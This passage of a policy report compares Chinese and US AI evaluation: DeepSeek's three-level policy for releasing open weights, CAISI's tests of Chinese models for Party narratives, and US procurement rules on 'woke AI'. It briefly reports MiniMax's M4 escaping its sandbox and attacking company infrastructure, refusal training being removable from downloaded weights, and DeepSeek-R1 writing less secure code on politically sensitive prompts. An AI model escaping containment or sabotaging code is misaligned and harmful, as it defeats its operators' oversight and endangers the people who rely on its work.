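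Two weeks of evaluation can do little about how people use a model after its release. Z.ai protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. When someone downloads the weights, only the refusal training comes with them, and the user can undo it. The licence requires a safety review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service, so the requirement would not apply to most criminals.

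DeepSeek's new policy, which the company summarized publicly on 3 December 2026, deals with this problem more directly. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether protections work. Testing tendencies matters because a model that can deceive people may not be inclined to. DeepSeek assesses models intended for open-weight release separately from its own online services, and tests them without the filters that protect those services.

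The policy then sorts each model into one of three levels by comparing it with other companies' models in each area of risk. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) sets them out:

| Level | Capability in the area of risk | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models that companies keep under their own control | Further analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, protective measures and approval by its ethics committee |
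| L3 | At or above those frontier models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. As described, this process has all four parts of an object of evaluation: a harm, a measured capability, a threshold and a decision that depends on the result. Neither the Chinese nor the US government has published anything as complete for catastrophic risk.

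The levels are relative to competing models, though. If a rival releases a stronger open model, a DeepSeek model that would have been L2 may become L1 and no longer need the committee's approval. The reasoning is that a model adds little danger when people can already download a better one. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release would make the next one easier to justify, and the best open models could become very dangerous even if no single release added much danger. The risk would depend largely on where DeepSeek has drawn its red lines and how thoroughly it assesses L1 models.

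DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal and product teams, among others, and can invite outside experts. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep their safety promises when safety conflicts with business. DeepSeek records the safety margin for an L3 model internally, so outsiders would have trouble checking it.

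MiniMax has already restricted some capabilities in the public version of its new M4 model and is offering them separately to a limited group of Chinese research institutions, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. During evaluation and training, M4 had broken out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked the company's infrastructure.

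These cases weaken the claim that Chinese companies care only about passing the filing test. They also make Chinese practice look more like American practice, since in both countries the developer mostly decides what to do about a dangerous capability.

### Whether anyone in Beijing is in charge

In July 2026 Asia Society concluded that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator", which it blamed on a gap between expertise and authority. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT know how to test models but have no power to block them. The CAC can block a public service but specialises in online information. The ministries for industry, public security and state security each have a claim to oversee part of the subject.

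Asia Society found a similar gap in the United States, where CAISI has the expertise but no power over releases. But American testers have closer ties to security agencies and developers than Chinese testers do. The Department of Energy and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Chinese technical institutes do not seem to have comparable arrangements for classified testing. Secret programmes are hard to rule out in either country, but if the Chinese institutes did not know about one, American evaluators would have no one to discuss it with.

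Newer evidence mostly supports the judgement. The industry ministry's July benchmark adds another tester without settling who is in charge. Framework 3.0, from September, proposes spot checks by regulators but is voluntary. The policies from DeepSeek and MiniMax leave the decision to the companies. CNCERT's initiative is the most likely exception, because it combines a technical body with guidance from the CAC, but two months after it was announced, Asia Society still saw no one clearly in charge.

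Chinese legal scholars describe the same gap. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law said in an interview that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red teaming. According to a summary of the interview in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models. They want a permanent centre where industry, safety experts and regulators would assess these risks together.

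Talks with the United States might change this. Asia Society expects that they could push China to concentrate its testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members and give that group more power. US officials would then have a counterpart, but so far they, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended.

### Adding dangerous-capability tests to the existing rules

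China could also use its existing system to test for catastrophic capabilities. In 2025, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* proposed that Chinese regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers adopt safety policies. Under such a policy, a developer commits to testing for certain dangerous capabilities and states in advance what it will do if a model has them. DeepSeek has adopted one voluntarily.

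The proposal fits these policies into China's four-phase emergency management system, which officials already use for other disasters. Testing before release would be part of the prevention phase, and repeated testing after release would be part of the monitoring phase. The paper also compares China's rules with the European Union's code of practice and recent US state laws, and finds that governments are converging on policies of this kind. A Chinese requirement would therefore not look like a concession to Washington, which should make it easier to win support for it in Beijing.

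To cover catastrophic capabilities, the filing system would need more than a thirty-second risk on its list. Companies would have to test models with their filters off, using tasks that show whether an attack or a laboratory procedure would work. Regulators would need a separate threshold for each danger instead of one overall average, and specialists to check the results. Provincial offices that now try out chatbots through test accounts could not do this alone, so Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT or CNCERT would probably have to help. Whichever body took on the work would gain some of the authority that Asia Society found missing.

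Only a few companies would need the full tests, because most services that go through filing are far from the frontier. The existing duty to repeat the safety assessment after an important update would also help, since GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score through further training of the same underlying model.

The filing rules would still not cover models that a company keeps in-house or offers only abroad. Publishing weights is also different from running a service, so unless the new rules covered the release of weights too, a regulator could hold up a company's chatbot while anyone could download the model behind it.

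A general AI law could close these gaps. A group of leading legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed one that would require developers of foundation models to monitor, assess and take technical measures against "extreme safety risks", including loss of control, throughout a model's life. The proposal would apply the same duties to agents. AI Safety in China says such duties are now more likely to appear in any national AI law, but it is unclear whether or when China will pass one.

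## Whether American evaluation also judges political content

The US government evaluates the political content of AI models as well as their capabilities, so ideological testing is not unique to China. In 2025 CAISI measured how often Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions, and federal agencies must now check that the language models they buy are truthful and politically neutral. However, neither the CAISI evaluation nor the purchasing requirement determines which chatbots the public can use.

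### CAISI's test for Communist Party narratives

The government was doing this work before it publicly gave CAISI the job. By early July 2025, the State and Commerce Departments were asking Chinese models standard questions in Chinese and English to see how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) attributes this to a US government memo. A State Department official said the government might publish the results to raise awareness of ideological bias.

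Later that month, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told CAISI to study advanced Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". The same list of actions also addressed American political disputes. It called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from NIST's guide to managing AI risks, although CSET pointed out that the guide does not specifically mention misinformation. It also called for limiting government contracts to developers whose models are free from "top-down ideological bias".

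CAISI published its first political results on 30 September 2025, as part of a wider evaluation of three DeepSeek models. The political test had 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

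The rates behind the fourfold ratio were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says that DeepSeek V3.1 aligned with misleading talking points in 5 percent of its English responses and 12 percent of its Chinese ones. The American models must also have echoed some of the narratives, because the ratio could not be calculated if their rate were zero. They may have picked these up from their training data, or the graders may have mistaken clumsy answers for Party narratives.

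The results depend heavily on who wrote the list of narratives and decided which were misleading. NIST's announcement does not say who did this. It says CAISI built some of its private tests with academic institutions and other federal agencies. The State Department is a plausible partner because it was already using a similar set of questions.

### The Kimi K2 Thinking results

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, in four languages and reported a "CCP alignment score" for each. An answer's score is the percentage of Party talking points attached to the question that it agrees with, so an answer that agrees with two of five scores 40 percent. CAISI then averages the scores across all the questions.

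Kimi K2 Thinking aligned with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. CAISI described it as only minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic.

CAISI had expanded both the questions and the list of narratives, and it warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones. These figures therefore do not show that Chinese models became more obedient after DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI also ran some other models on the expanded set, and in Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

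The gap between languages suggests that English-only tests such as InfoOps Bench understate how much political filtering a Chinese model does for users in China. The gap has at least two possible causes. Moonshot may have concentrated its content training on Chinese, the language of most of its domestic users. Or the model may have absorbed official positions from the Chinese internet, where censors have removed many alternative views. CAISI's score cannot be used to distinguish between these causes.

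The score may also miss some censorship. A model that declined to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests would presumably score zero because it repeated no talking points, unless CAISI counts a refusal as alignment. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both showed this kind of avoidance in InfoOps Bench.

### Which 2026 reports kept the measure

CAISI's main reports on Chinese models in 2026 have dealt with subjects other than political content. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 has no section on political narratives, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 was about hacking.

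This does not show that CAISI has dropped the test. The Action Plan let CAISI decide what to publish, and CAISI's mandate still covers foreign influence through adversaries' models. The centre may still be running the test without reporting the scores, or it may have had more urgent work as Chinese models became better at hacking.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in June that Chinese models' ideological alignment with the Party "is deepening with every new model" (CNAS, 2026). CAISI's two sets of published scores cannot establish such a trend. GLM-5.2, which came out a few days later, also fits the claim poorly, because it showed little political filtering in InfoOps Bench, at least in English.

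### The order against "woke AI"

American developers face a political standard of their own when they sell to the federal government. On 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that agencies buy:

- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
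- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be a nonpartisan tool. Its developer must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

That December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, explained how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

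A vendor must give the agency its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and how it performed in tests, and instructions for users. It must also give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. Much of this is paperwork that large developers already produce.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the model's hidden instructions, details of its content filters, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. One such test uses pairs of prompts on political subjects. A tester might ask for a speech in favour of a tax cut and another against it, then check whether the model writes both equally well.

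Agencies can also ask whether anyone modified the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. A vendor selling a product built on a Chinese model might then have to disclose what the developer did to get through the CAC's filing process, and the agency could count those steps against the model.

The guidance does not ban any particular model, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The law firm still considers the guidance the federal government's most significant AI regulation so far, because the government buys so much that its purchasing terms can affect how companies develop their products.

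The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It does not cover general standards and methods for testing AI, so it does not apply to CAISI's public work on evaluation. The purchasing rule and CAISI's test of Chinese models came from the same political programme, but neither depends on the other's results.

### Whether any government test enforces the order

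Agencies have applied the guidance in different ways. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains one of the more demanding versions. Its contract clause requires vendors to test for ideological bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and to check every year that the model still complies. If a vendor does not fix a violation, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. But the vendor runs the tests, and the clause sets no score at which a model counts as biased. The clause also does not cover management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the department's laboratories.

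The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, came closer to creating a government test. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma. The draft would have let the government use its own benchmarks to check models for "unsolicited ideological content". The government would not have had to show those benchmarks to the vendor, even if the vendor lost a contract because its model failed them.

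GSA softened the clause after industry objected. The June draft dropped the reference to DEI and required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The privacy group EPIC and its allies still warned that undefined neutrality standards could let an administration pressure developers to change their models for political reasons.

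GSA's final version, issued at the end of September, removed most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in "partisan or ideological judgments". Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models put accuracy and objectivity first (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the government kept the right to run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend its use of a model at any time.

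The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is due to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The executive order and OMB's guidance still apply. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government contracts at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah" and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was more wary, telling Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’* that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people".

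GSA's clause provides a right to test but specifies no questions, scoring method or pass mark, and OMB's guidance relies on what vendors disclose. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises OMB for letting companies evaluate themselves, when its earlier guidance on buying AI called for independent evaluation.

Hickok's main example is Grok, xAI's chatbot. Civil society groups, including Hickok's own, told OMB that Grok had promoted a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. The government still kept expanding its use of Grok. Agencies may have tested the model privately and been satisfied with the version they bought, but the public cannot see any results. When Hickok wrote in March, the order had done little to restrain a model with well-publicised political problems.

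### How the American measures differ from the filing test

| | China's filing test | CAISI's narrative test | US purchasing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Forbidden political content and other listed harms reaching the public | Chinese government influence on users elsewhere | Inaccurate or ideologically biased answers in government work |
| Quantity measured | Share of answers free of 31 risks, and two refusal rates | Share of listed Party talking points that a model aligns with | No common measure |
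| Pass mark | 90 percent for the main test | None | No published score |
| Decision | Whether a company can launch a public service | No decision depends directly on the score | Whether an agency buys or keeps a model |
| Scale | 1,245 filed services by the end of October 2026 | A few models in 2025 | Models sold to federal agencies |

The largest difference is what happens to a developer that fails to satisfy the government. An American company can turn down federal contracts and offer the same model to everyone else, which China's filing rules prevent a Chinese company from doing at home. Losing federal business could still hurt an American company badly, and some might change their main model rather than maintain a separate version for the government. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Will that even the final GSA clause leaves some room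 for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor".

CAISI's test is further from censorship because it only measures what a model leaves out or distorts. Americans can still download DeepSeek's models and interpret the scores themselves. But the test requires the government to judge which political claims are true. Some Party narratives contradict well-documented events, while others may be interpretations of foreign policy on which historians disagree. A grader with a fixed list of narratives has to treat both as errors.

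The two governments' written instructions are also opposed. The American order requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty and not to favour an ideology, while the Chinese standard protects a particular ideology, the "socialist core values". A neutrality rule can still become partisan if officials treat only their opponents' views as ideology, and GSA's first draft gave just one example of a dogma. But American companies, courts and advocacy groups can challenge such language in public, and GSA removed that language within months.

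### One security concern, two opposite answer keys

Both governments treat political answers as a security matter. The Chinese standard puts threats to state power first on its list of risks. NIST said that both the censorship in DeepSeek's models and their weak security could pose a risk to US national security. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned more broadly that a company adopting an AI model also brings in "the influence of those who developed and trained it".

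Some technical evidence suggests that political training can affect more than political answers. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned subjects sensitive to the Party. The finding does not show that anyone intended this. Shanghai AI Laboratory found that a little contaminated data can make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects, which suggests how it could happen by accident.

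Chinese regulators worry that a model will weaken the Party's account of events, while American officials worry that it will spread that account. Suppose a model is asked what happened in Beijing in June 1989 and answers that soldiers killed large numbers of civilians. A Chinese grader would mark the answer as a violation, while an American grader would find no Party narrative in it. If the model answered that the government had acted correctly to restore order, the Chinese grader would probably accept the answer and the American grader would probably mark it as Party narrative.

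A bland answer could pass both tests, but the two governments could hardly set a joint standard for questions where one wants the answer that the other is trying to detect.

This dispute would also make it harder for the two countries to exchange information about other dangers. CAISI, the natural American participant, has published scores for how closely Chinese models follow the Party line. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used the same DeepSeek evaluation to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Chinese evaluators could reasonably suspect that anything they disclosed about their models' weaknesses would be used in a similar announcement. They could also answer American complaints about censorship by pointing to the order against "woke AI", even though the two systems differ greatly in reach.

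An exchange limited to named dangers such as hacking would avoid most of this, particularly if both sides agreed not to use what they learned to promote their own companies. CAISI has already assessed Chinese models' capabilities without publishing a score for their politics, in its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. CrowdStrike's result would be harder to investigate together. Both governments have reason to care if a few politically sensitive words make a model write unsafe code, but they would first have to agree on a list of the words.
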